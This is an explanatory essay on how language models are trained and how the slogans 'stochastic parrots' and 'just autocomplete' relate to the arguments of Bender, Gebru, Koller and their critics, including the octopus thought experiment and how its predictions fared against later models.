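# How "stochastic parrots" and "just autocomplete" drifted from the arguments behind them

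## How language models are trained, and what the two slogans say of them

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to pieces of text based on the surrounding text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people disagree sharply about what these systems can do and whether they understand anything. Two phrases dominate the sceptical side of the public debate. "Stochastic parrots" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of ever larger models by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. "Just autocomplete", which has no single source, likens a chatbot to the phone keyboard that suggests the next word. It is shorthand for several related arguments about how developers train these models.

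People often repeat both phrases without the definitions and reasons that first came with them. Judging the phrases requires some knowledge of how a language model works, and one short sentence is enough to show the basics.

### Tokens and next-token prediction

Before a model can process a text, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives the example of "unbelievable", which is cut into "un", "believ" and "able". Common English words mostly stay whole, so it does little harm to think of a token as a word.

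The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which a model receives the words "So long and thanks for" and outputs a probability for each candidate next token: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To generate text, a program picks one of the candidates, often by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the input. If it picks "all", the model runs again on "So long and thanks for all" and outputs new probabilities, including 0.77 for "the". This repeats until the program picks a special token that marks the end. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the chance here comes from the weighted draw.

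Assigning a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far, is next-token prediction. The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token in position $i$, and each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. In the example, the chance that "So long and thanks for" continues with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

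The model's probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over a body of text that commonly contains 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026). At every position, the model predicts the next token and the text supplies the correct answer, such as "long" after "So" and "and" after "So long". The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. In the earlier example, the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the next token is "all", and about 2.53 if it is "that". An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to lower the penalty.

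Jurafsky and Martin argue that this exercise can teach a model more than word order, because many blanks are hard to fill without information about the world. Completing "The square root of 4 is" calls for arithmetic, and completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" calls for literary history. The same exercise can also teach a model unwanted associations. For example, a model trained on many instances of "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors with men.

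### From base model to assistant

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it makes a poor assistant. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's 2022 introduction to its InstructGPT models, compares their response with that of the earlier GPT-3 to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responds with more requests of the same kind, to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang. This is a sensible continuation, since the original request might well appear in a list of exercises. InstructGPT's answer begins "People went to the moon". Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from safely doing the task a user wants done.

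Even a base model larger and much more recent than GPT-3 behaves differently from an assistant. Lambert gives the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was" to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base and to Tülu 3 405B, an assistant made from it. The base model writes "George W. Bush" and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The assistant names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. Lambert calls the base model "a glorified autocomplete model", so the comparison has a respectable technical use. But both models produced the right name. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a base model can answer plain factual questions if the prompt is laid out like a quiz, with "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, because answers tend to follow that pattern in the training text.

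Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in several parts. In instruction tuning, developers continue next-token prediction on instructions paired with good responses. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt, and the training makes the preferred kind more probable. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, a program can judge the answer by comparing the final result with the known solution or by running the code.

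Preference training and training on checkable tasks generally use reinforcement learning, that is, learning from rewards. The model generates a complete answer, the answer receives a single score, and the training adjusts the model to raise the expected score. Lambert writes the goal as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the whole answer and $r$ the reward. The last term measures how far the model has moved from an earlier version of itself, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement counts against it.

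The assistant still writes one token at a time, and the product formula still gives the probability of its whole answer, but the meaning of the numbers changes. In a base model, 0.44 for "all" estimates how often "all" comes next in text like the training text. After reinforcement learning, it is better read as the rate at which the model picks "all" on the way to answers that score well. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026), an explanatory essay, concludes that by then the model is not predicting any specific token in a meaningful sense. That goes a little far, because the penalty term in Lambert's formula keeps the model close to its earlier, predictive version. The essay also credits reinforcement learning with much of what people call intelligent in current systems. Lambert treats it as an open question whether this training teaches new abilities or draws out ones the base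 model already had.

### Three meanings of "next-token predictor"

Someone who calls a chatbot a next-token predictor may be describing how it writes, how its developers trained it, or what it computes between input and output. People switch between these meanings without noticing, which causes much of the disagreement over the slogans.

"Autocomplete" accurately describes how nearly all chatbots write, both before and after post-training. Diffusion models are an exception because they don't produce their tokens in sequence. Jurafsky and Martin say of answering questions and following instructions that "it's all just predicting tokens", but they don't mean "just" dismissively, since the same chapter credits models with enormous amounts of knowledge.

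The label "next-token predictor" fits pretraining and instruction tuning, but not reinforcement learning. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column against the slogans in The Argument, Kelsey Piper wrote that today's chatbots are not simply next-token predictors. A reader objected that language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production. That is true of how the models generate text, but Piper was right about how companies train them.

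Neither fact shows what a model computes. For example, two programs could complete sums, one by looking them up in a stored table of every sum up to 99 + 99 and the other by adding. Both would print "12" after "7 + 5 =". Within the table's range, both would also produce their output one token at a time and assign identical probabilities, so an observer could not tell them apart by the form of their output.

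*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) explains that the point holds for text in general. By the product formula above, any probability distribution over whole documents can be written as a chain of next-token probabilities. So for any process that produces text, whether a novelist, a theorem prover or a table of word counts, some next-token predictor would match its output exactly. We therefore learn very little about the process inside a system from the fact that it emits tokens in order.

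Cao and Vempala point out that the equivalence ignores how much computation a task takes. A program free to compose a whole sentence beginning "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" could choose two primes first and multiply them to get the number. A system that must continue from the given number has to factor it, and for large enough numbers nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. Writing in order can thus make some tasks harder. A 2025 survey, *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, traces several familiar weaknesses to writing in order, among them errors that accumulate as the text grows. But the factoring example is also a reason to doubt the dismissive use of the label, since predicting the next token can be as hard as any problem whose answer someone might write down.

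Finding out how a model makes its predictions requires examining its internals. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes an example from Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Researchers there studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a next-token task. They found that the model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares such quantities by rotating the curves. This is very different from looking up which word tends to follow which. But predicting line breaks is one narrow skill, and the finding doesn't establish whether the model understands what the line is about.

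### The slogans, and four questions to put to them

"Just autocomplete" has many variants. Piper lists "spicy autocomplete" and "word guessing program", and Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, adds "glorified autocomplete" and "just next-token predictors". All of them name the task of continuing text, and most use a belittling word in place of an argument. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), the philosopher Alex Grzankowski agrees that engineers build the models by next-token prediction but argues that reducing them to "just" that underrates them.

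"Stochastic parrot" is a claim that the system itself lacks something, whatever task it performs. In the short version on Bender's lecture slides, a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together linguistic forms" from its training data, "without any reference to meaning". Autocomplete, by contrast, is a task, which a system could perform in any number of ways.

Lin describes how phrases like these turn into folk theories, informal accounts that people use to make sense of a technology. People apply an analogy beyond its original, limited purpose, and they treat a real feature of the systems as a judgment on everything the systems are or could be. Only comparing texts can show whether that has happened in a given case, and four questions make the comparison possible.

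1. Which systems does the claim cover? The 2021 paper defines language models as systems trained on "string prediction tasks", which describes a base model well. A chatbot has been through post-training too, and a deployed system also has prompts, memory, search and other software around the model. The additions can matter a great deal. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connects a language model to public genetics databases: it scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. A claim about the bare model may be true and still tell a user little about the product.

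2. What does the speaker mean by "understand"? Lin separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. Bender's work uses a narrower, technical notion, on which meaning is the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey by it. A system could have the functional kind and lack the others, so two people can both be right while one affirms and the other denies that a chatbot understands.

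3. Is the claim a definition or a prediction about ability? If "parrot" is simply a name for any system that learned from text alone, no performance can refute it. If it means that a model can only repeat what its training text contains, tests can. Liu reports that Rethlas, an agent that runs an OpenAI model in a loop of writing and checking proofs, took just under five hours to find a counterexample to a 2017 conjecture about polynomials. The prediction fails against a result like that. The definition survives it, at the price of saying nothing about what such systems can do.

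4. What conclusion does the speaker draw? The Association for Psychological Science warns authors that language models can generate text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin files this under the autocomplete misconception, which seems harsh: as a reason to check a model's output before publishing it, the sentence is sound. Piper complains of a much longer leap, in which the critic Tyler Austin Harper offered an essay on what language models lack as a rebuttal to forecasts about employment. A system with no communicative intent might still do a clerk's work, so the premise about intent, even if it is true, leaves the forecast where it was.

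## What the stochastic parrots paper argued

Most of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* deals with the question in its subtitle, "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" Bender and Gebru presented the paper in March 2021 at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The other listed authors were Angelina McMillan-Major, a doctoral student in linguistics, and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for the Google researcher Margaret Mitchell. Google had refused to let its employees sign the paper, and Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs in the dispute.

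*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* contains no experiments of its own. Bender describes it as a survey and position paper in her 2022 slides about it, and she told UW News much the same for *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021). Its evidence comes from other people's studies, so a reader who wants to know how well a claim is supported has to go back to them.

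Only about a seventh of the paper's main text, section 5 and the first part of section 6, argues that language models do not understand language, and the abstract doesn't mention the subject. The rest of the main text covers what large models cost, what goes into their training data, whom they may harm and what researchers should do differently.

### The models the paper covers

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines language models as systems trained on "string prediction tasks", in which they predict a token from either the text before it or the text on both sides. This definition is wider than the next-token prediction behind ChatGPT because it includes BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks in a sentence. Researchers mostly used BERT to classify text or pick answers, and it was never a chatbot. The definition also covers n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words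 before it and which engineers had used in speech recognition since the 1980s.

A table in the paper lists twelve recent models. It begins with BERT, at 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text, and ends with Google's Switch-C, at 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes. That is about 4,600 times as many parameters and 47 times as much text, within two years. GPT-3, near the end of the list, has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI introduced InstructGPT the year after the paper appeared, so the paper was written before assistants of today's kind were available.

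"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" treats language models of all sizes as the same kind of system. In its account, larger models differ in how much data they are trained on and how many people they can affect. The paper expects models to keep growing for as long as growth improves performance. It doesn't predict that the improvement will stop, but asks whether it justifies the expense and risks.

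### Energy, money and undocumented data

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first discusses the environmental impact of training language models. It cites a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, who estimated that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Training the smaller version of BERT once, without a search, took roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States, so estimates depend heavily on what counts as training. Strubell's group also estimated that researchers using the same kind of search spent about $150,000 on computing to gain 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

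The environmental argument in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is mainly about who bears the harm. The paper asks whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which is threatened by rising seas, or in flooded parts of Sudan to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody is building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. It proposes modest remedies, urging researchers to report energy use and training time and to treat efficiency as a measure of quality. It also notes that running a widely used model may eventually take more energy than training it.

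The section on training data argues that a huge collection of web text can still be narrow. For GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, OpenAI gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered a much larger web crawl to keep pages that resembled the GPT-2 collection, plus Wikipedia and books. The makers of another large corpus removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad words", most of them sexual. This removes pornography, but also pages on which gay men use words such as "twink" about themselves. Even a balanced collection would become dated, and the paper warns of "value-lock", in which a model keeps repeating older ways of describing people after a social movement has changed them.

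Testing a finished model for bias is of limited help, because an auditor has to know in advance which groups to check, and automatic tools that score text for toxicity tend to give higher scores to sentences that merely name a marginalised group. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" therefore recommends starting earlier, with developers budgeting for documentation and collecting only as much text as that budget covers. The paper's closest answer to its own question, "How big is too big?", is that a dataset is too big when its makers can't document what is in it.

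The paper's argument about energy and data doesn't depend on whether a language model understands anything.

### Benchmarks and spurious cues

Section 5, "Down the Garden Path", is about wasted research effort. BERT had set records on GLUE, SQuAD and SWAG, benchmarks meant to test language understanding or common sense, and about 26% of a sample of papers from three leading conferences since 2018 cited it. If those records had little to do with understanding, a good part of the field was working on the wrong thing. "Stochastic Parrots" says bluntly that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models perform these tasks.

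"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" supports the sentence in two ways. First, it cites two experimental studies of what happens to a model's score when researchers remove spurious cues, accidental features of the test questions that give away the answers.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, used a test in which each item has a claim, a reason for it and two possible "warrants", assumptions that would connect the reason to a conclusion. One warrant supports the claim and the other supports its opposite. For example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all other search engines redirect to Google.

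BERT's best run scored 77%. Guessing would give 50%, and people without training averaged about 80%. Niven and Kao distrusted the result because an item like this seems to require knowing what a monopoly is and that Google is a search engine. They found that the word "not" was a clue to the answer. In 64% of all items it appeared in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant was the right one 61% of the time. Among the test items alone, that warrant was right only 52% of the time, so BERT must have used other cues too.

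Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claims or the reasons. This left no argument to comprehend, yet the best run still reached 71%. Adding only the reasons raised that to 75%, and adding only the claims raised it to 73%. They add these gains of four and two points to the 71% and conclude that cues account for the entire 77%, but gains from separate inputs need not add up.

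Their last experiment is much stronger. They made a second version of each item by negating the claim, so the claim became that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the other warrant became the right one. Every warrant is then correct once and incorrect once, so its wording no longer helps in picking the answer. Someone who follows the argument should find the new items no harder than the old ones. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its median was about 50%, the same as guessing.

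Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. They also call it "a very strong learner", because it had learned better than simpler models when to ignore "not" and look for subtler cues. Both remarks concern one model after training on 1,210 examples.

The other study, *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* by Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), is less clear-cut. They automated the search for cues with a program that trains simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset, removes the items they most reliably get right, and repeats. They applied it to SNLI, a test in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The best model's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while human accuracy stayed high.

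That is a large drop, but guessing on a three-way question gives about 33%, and discarding easy items will lower the score whatever made them easy. Le Bras and colleagues also found that a model trained on the filtered data, a third of the original amount, did better on some tests designed to catch shortcuts. Accuracy rose from 28% to 46% on one test, which used sentence pairs in which the second repeats a run of words from the first but doesn't follow from it. So at least some of the reliance on cues came from the dataset, and the same model learned something more general from data with fewer of them.

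These studies justify distrust of benchmark scores from 2019 and 2020, and Niven and Kao's is good evidence that BERT did not comprehend the arguments in that test. But two studies of particular models can't show that no language model understands anything, yet "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says that the absence of understanding "can be shown by careful manipulation of the test data".

The second support is theoretical. Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had argued in 2020, with a thought experiment about an octopus, that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They reasoned that languages pair form with meaning, and that a language model has no access to meaning because its training data consist only of form. If this is right, it holds for every model trained that way, however large, even one that passes every test BERT failed. The general denial of understanding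 in section 5 depends on this argument.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" treats what BERT and GPT-3 learn about the structure of language as an interesting open question, but it questions whether beating one benchmark after another brings anyone closer to a machine that understands.

### The sentence that defines a stochastic parrot

Section 6 turns from BERT's test scores to models that write. Its first part, "Coherence in the Eye of the Beholder", begins with an example from Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, two researchers on extremism. They asked GPT-3 a question about a Russian mercenary group, and it produced a fluent career history of the group's leader, with dates and postings. The section uses this example to explain why such a text seems to come from somebody who means what it says.

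"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that readers supply the meaning they find in GPT-3's text. A speaker wants to convey something and chooses words in view of what the listener already knows and believes, and the listener works out what the speaker must have meant. Readers do the same with an author they have never met, by forming a rough picture of who wrote the text and what that person takes for granted. The habit is so strong that they do it even when there is no author.

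That conclusion depends on the claim that a language model's text has no communicative intent behind it, nor "any model of the world", nor any model of the reader's state of mind. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues for this claim on the grounds that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine has no ability to do so. This bears directly on intent, but it is a weaker reason for denying a model of the world, because a system might form some internal representation of how things are without wanting to tell anyone. The paper cites no study of a model's internals on this point, so here too it relies on the argument from form.

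"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model, contrary to how its output may seem, is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data "according to probabilistic information about how they combine ...".

"Haphazardly" makes sense if it means without a plan, in that nobody chose the system's words to communicate something. It is easy to misread in its everyday sense, as if the words came out in no particular order. But the same sentence describes the system as following probabilities, and a few lines earlier "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" grants that models like GPT-3 can stay on topic over several paragraphs.

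"Probabilistic information" covers everything the model has learned about which forms go together, and it makes the parrot stochastic. In her slides, Bender shortens the definition and leaves out the clause about probabilistic information. The shorter version sounds more dismissive because nothing qualifies "haphazardly".

It is unclear how much copying the sentence describes. If the "sequences of linguistic forms" are words and short phrases, the description fits nearly any text. If they are whole passages, the sentence is a factual claim that model output is a patchwork of quotations. The paper cites a study that extracted personal details from a model's training data, which proves that models sometimes reproduce their sources. The paper doesn't claim, and the study doesn't prove, that they always do.

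The most important phrase in the description is "without any reference to meaning." Meaning here depends on what a speaker intends to convey. A system could keep track of the fact that Paris is in France, use it correctly in many contexts and still fit the description, as long as it intends nothing by its words. Someone who uses "meaning" more loosely will take the phrase to mean that the system can't do this either. The remark about having no model of the world makes this reading more likely, so the misunderstanding would not be entirely the reader's fault.

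Mitchell has since defended the phrase as a guard against treating AI systems as human. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, doubts that the phrase was intended for this purpose. The essay grants that the paper warns of the danger, but says the warning comes in the paragraph after the definition. The paper's text favours Mitchell's account, because the definition opens by contrasting what the model is with how it seems to an observer, and it follows several paragraphs about how readers construct meaning.

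Bender has kept to this explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), an encyclopedia article completed in January 2026, she writes that people have to imagine a mind behind the text to make sense of language, and that chatbots set off the same reflex. She names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, none of which existed when she first made the claim, and holds that at a fundamental level they too only manipulate linguistic form.

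### From misplaced trust to harm

In the paragraph after the definition, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concludes that fluent text is risky because readers assume that somebody meant it and will answer for it.

Some of the harms the paper describes depend on this assumption. McGuffie and Newhouse showed that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. From this, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" infers that extremists could fill a message board with such posts, so that a potential recruit feels surrounded by like-minded people. In machine translation, a smooth sentence can hide an error. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated "good morning" in his Arabic Facebook post as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. The man did mean something by his post, but the police took the mistranslation for his meaning.

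Other harms can occur without deceiving a reader. A model that has absorbed prejudice from its training data can distort a system that sorts documents or expands search queries, and the people affected may never see any text the model produced. A determined user may also extract private information from a model. The paper notes that this last risk does not depend on how coherent the text seems.

So the warnings depend less on the parrot claim than the title suggests. Even the risk from fluent text comes mainly from the lack of an accountable author. A model with a fair grasp of chemistry or politics could still flood a forum with posts that nobody is accountable for. In the section's summary, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" makes accountability the central concern and connects it to responsibility for the truth of what a text states.

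"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends that researchers consider energy and money before they start a project, choose their data with care, and write down what a dataset contains, what it is for and who might suffer from its errors. It also suggests "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why, and value sensitive design, a family of methods for finding out whom a technology will affect and what those people care about.

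"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes seriously one objection to its own advice. Larger language models had helped improve speech recognition, and with it automatic captions for deaf people, who may lose out if researchers stop building larger models. The paper suggests that there may be other ways to improve captions. If large models prove necessary, it proposes keeping them for that purpose and limiting the harm from generated text, perhaps through regulation or by watermarking the text so that others can detect it.

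"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concludes by asking researchers to weigh the risks "while pursuing this research direction", not to stop the research. It is stricter about systems designed to pass for human. It calls work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development", where developers need to understand the consequences before they go ahead.

### How far the denial of understanding reaches

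Critics who attribute a sweeping claim to the paper have a basis for it in the text. The paper states in its introduction that language models "are not performing natural language understanding", with no exception for larger or later ones. It adds in section 5 that they have no access to meaning, and in section 6 that they have no model of the world. Its definition of a language model covers every system trained to predict text, from n-gram models to Switch-C.

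The claim concerns what a system can learn from text alone, so it doesn't settle the case of a model that also learns from images, actions or the results of running code. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" briefly considers one kind of larger system, in which other software steers a model towards a certain style or topic. It says in a footnote that such steering doesn't amount to communicative intent, and proposes to test for that intent by whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the output. A company could meet that test by taking responsibility for its chatbot's statements, without changing the model.

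The phrase "stochastic parrot" sometimes describes a way of using a language model rather than a kind of machine. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* uses it only twice outside the title and a heading. The first use is the definition, which covers all language models. The second is in the discussion of captions, where the authors want to reduce the harms of models "used as stochastic parrots" and keep the same models for speech recognition. There the phrase refers to publishing a model's text as if somebody had meant it.

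The paper also sets no clear limit on how well language models can perform. Its introduction says that they succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", which seems to predict failure at other tasks, but the paper never lists those tasks. The authors also expected models to keep beating tests that were supposed to require understanding. When a model succeeds at something new, a defender can always reply that manipulating form must have been enough for that task too, so the claim works more like a definition than a prediction.

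## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

*Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the linguists Bender and Koller (2020), sets out in full the argument from form that the parrots paper relies on. They were reacting to research papers and news stories that described models such as BERT as understanding or comprehending text.

Bender and Koller also described specific tasks that a system trained only on form would fail, and people have since tried some of them on later models.

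### Expressions, intents and meaning

Form, in their terms, is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve by using language, such as passing on information, making a request, or being sociable. Intents are about something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" has a particular window in mind, but an intent can also be about something abstract or imaginary, like a bank account or a hypothetical world.

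Meaning is then a relation between the set of expressions, $E$, and the set of intents, $I$:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

$M$ is a set of pairs, each joining an expression to an intent it can evoke. "It's cold in here" belongs to several pairs, because a speaker can use it to describe a room or to ask someone to shut a window. Understanding an expression means working out the speaker's intent from it.

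Bender and Koller add a second relation, between expressions and their conventional meanings, which stay the same in every context. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls conventional meaning "linguistic meaning" and what a speaker intends to convey "speaker meaning". Understanding the first is usually a step towards understanding the second. A listener who hears "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera" may know every word and still have to work out that the photographer wanted a pose with one hand inside a coat flap.

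Bender and Koller argue that a language model trained only on text can learn neither speaker meaning (what someone is getting at) nor the conventional meaning of a word like "dog". They hold that even a conventional meaning needs an interpretation, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world, and that a learner can't get this from text. Most of the objections are to the stronger claim, about conventional meaning.

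### The argument in four steps

1. A language model is a system trained only to predict strings, so its training data consist only of form.
2. Meaning connects forms to something outside language: to communicative intents, or to the interpretations that conventional meanings require.
3. Form alone does not carry enough signal for a learner to work out either connection.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

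The word "only" in the first premise limits the argument considerably. The parrots paper omits the word when it defines language models as systems trained on string prediction tasks, so its definition could also cover a system that later received other training.

The second premise is a definition, but the third is a factual claim about what a learner can infer. It doesn't follow from the other two, because people often infer things that are missing from their data. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) gives the example of building a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity produced that movement. Human thoughts and purposes produced the text on the web, so anyone defending the argument has to explain why a learner couldn't infer some of them from the text.

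Part of the support for the third premise comes from research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after brief contact with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. These findings are good evidence that young children need interaction, but weak evidence about a system that processes trillions of tokens and learns by a different procedure. The main support for the premise comes from thought experiments.

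### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies very accurately. One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

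At first this may work. A and B mostly exchange small talk, and Bender and Koller accept that O could produce new sentences of that kind, because small talk only has to be coherent.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one, and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so he can't try the design. He notices that the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, which B often answered with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends the same reply. A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself.

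Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to turn them into a weapon. O has no idea what she is talking about, and would fail the test if A survived long enough to notice.

The story is close to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. Searle assumes that the answers are perfect and argues that there is still no understanding. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test, because people keep having new things to say about a changing world and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But O might instead learn rules that carry over to new messages, as a program can add numbers without looking up each sum.

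In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, Bender (2023) later put the listener in the octopus's place. Bender asks whether you could learn Thai alone in the National Library of Thailand, with unlimited time and food, if every document containing pictures or any language other than Thai had been removed. Bender answers that the only strategies that work bring in outside information, such as finding the translation of a book you already know well.

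In the 2026 essay *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, the blogger SE Gyges asks readers to imagine a much cleverer creature that lives for a million years and takes in every text message and phone call ever made. Gyges thinks it would understand the language. This creature is not very different from the original octopus, which was already hyper-intelligent and could listen for as long as it liked. The two sides therefore have opposite intuitions about nearly the same case, and neither intuition is much evidence about a trained model.

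### Running Java without ever seeing it run

Two smaller thought experiments leave out the reasoning and creativity that the bear problem requires. In the first, developers train a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The training data includes no compiler and no examples of what any program does with an input. The developers then ask the model to run a program and give the output.

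In the second, a model learns from English text and from a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It then has to answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

Bender and Koller call these tests ridiculous and unfair, and say that this is the point. Someone who knows Java can say what a program will do, but the training data leave out the information needed to do that. The Java case illustrates their argument most clearly because a program's meaning is easy to define as the function from its inputs to its outputs.

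### What became of the predictions

The article contains at least six predictions about what a system trained only on form would be unable to do.

1. Completing "Three plus five equals". Later systems refuted this one. In an appendix, Bender and Koller let GPT-2 continue the phrase five times. It gave seven, six, ten, five and, once, no number at all. They argued that the problem was beyond not just GPT-2 but "any pure LM", because it requires interpreting words in the world of arithmetic. GPT-3, which also learned only by predicting text, came out the same year. Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, a long commentary on the debate, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried the arithmetic prompts on GPT-3 and got correct answers. A correct answer doesn't prove that GPT-3 understood numbers, since that sum must appear on the web many times. But for the same reason, it was a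 mistake to predict that no language model could complete it.

2. Helping with the bear. Later systems refuted this as a prediction about useful text. GPT-2's suggestions included punching the bear and running to the store, and strapping the sticks to one's chest. With some effort over the prompt, Branwen got reasonable advice from GPT-3. Michael objects that roughly recalling official advice about bears is not the ability in question, which is coping with a new situation, and that a helper who needs such careful prompting is not much help. Post-training has largely removed the need for careful prompting, though it also takes a model outside the definition in the first premise.

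3. Responding usefully to the catapult. The verdict depends on the task. Gyges says that models trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult, and cites an early version of GPT-4, reportedly trained only on text, that worked out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It put the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book and laid the laptop on top. If the task is to give sensible instructions, the prediction has failed. If it is to build the thing, the prediction stands, but mainly because a language model has no hands.

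4. Picking out a coconut from a set of objects. Later systems left this untouched. A model that takes only text as input has no way to attempt it, and a model that also takes images has usually learned from images too.

5. Running Java or answering questions about photographs after the restricted training described above. This has become hard to test. Ordinary collections of code contain comments, documentation and tests that show what programs do, and developers train image models on pictures paired with text. The success of current models at both tasks therefore doesn't bear on the prediction.

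6. Failing "a sufficiently sensitive test". This was hard to test from the start, because the article doesn't specify the test. As with the parrots paper's claim about manipulating form, a defender can explain any success away. Translation is an example. If a system that had never seen a translated sentence came to match ordinary translation systems, Bender and Koller write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that it might only show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

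The failed predictions are the ones about tasks that a model could attempt in text. This is a problem for the third premise, because the article uses the bear and the sum as examples where a lack of meaning would show in a model's words.

On the other hand, GPT-2's failures were weak evidence. Michael points out that GPT-2 had learned to continue web text, not to write true or helpful sentences. People write more about black sheep than about white ones because white ones aren't worth mentioning. Likewise, a character in a story may get a sum wrong, so a model that gives a wrong answer may be continuing the story correctly.

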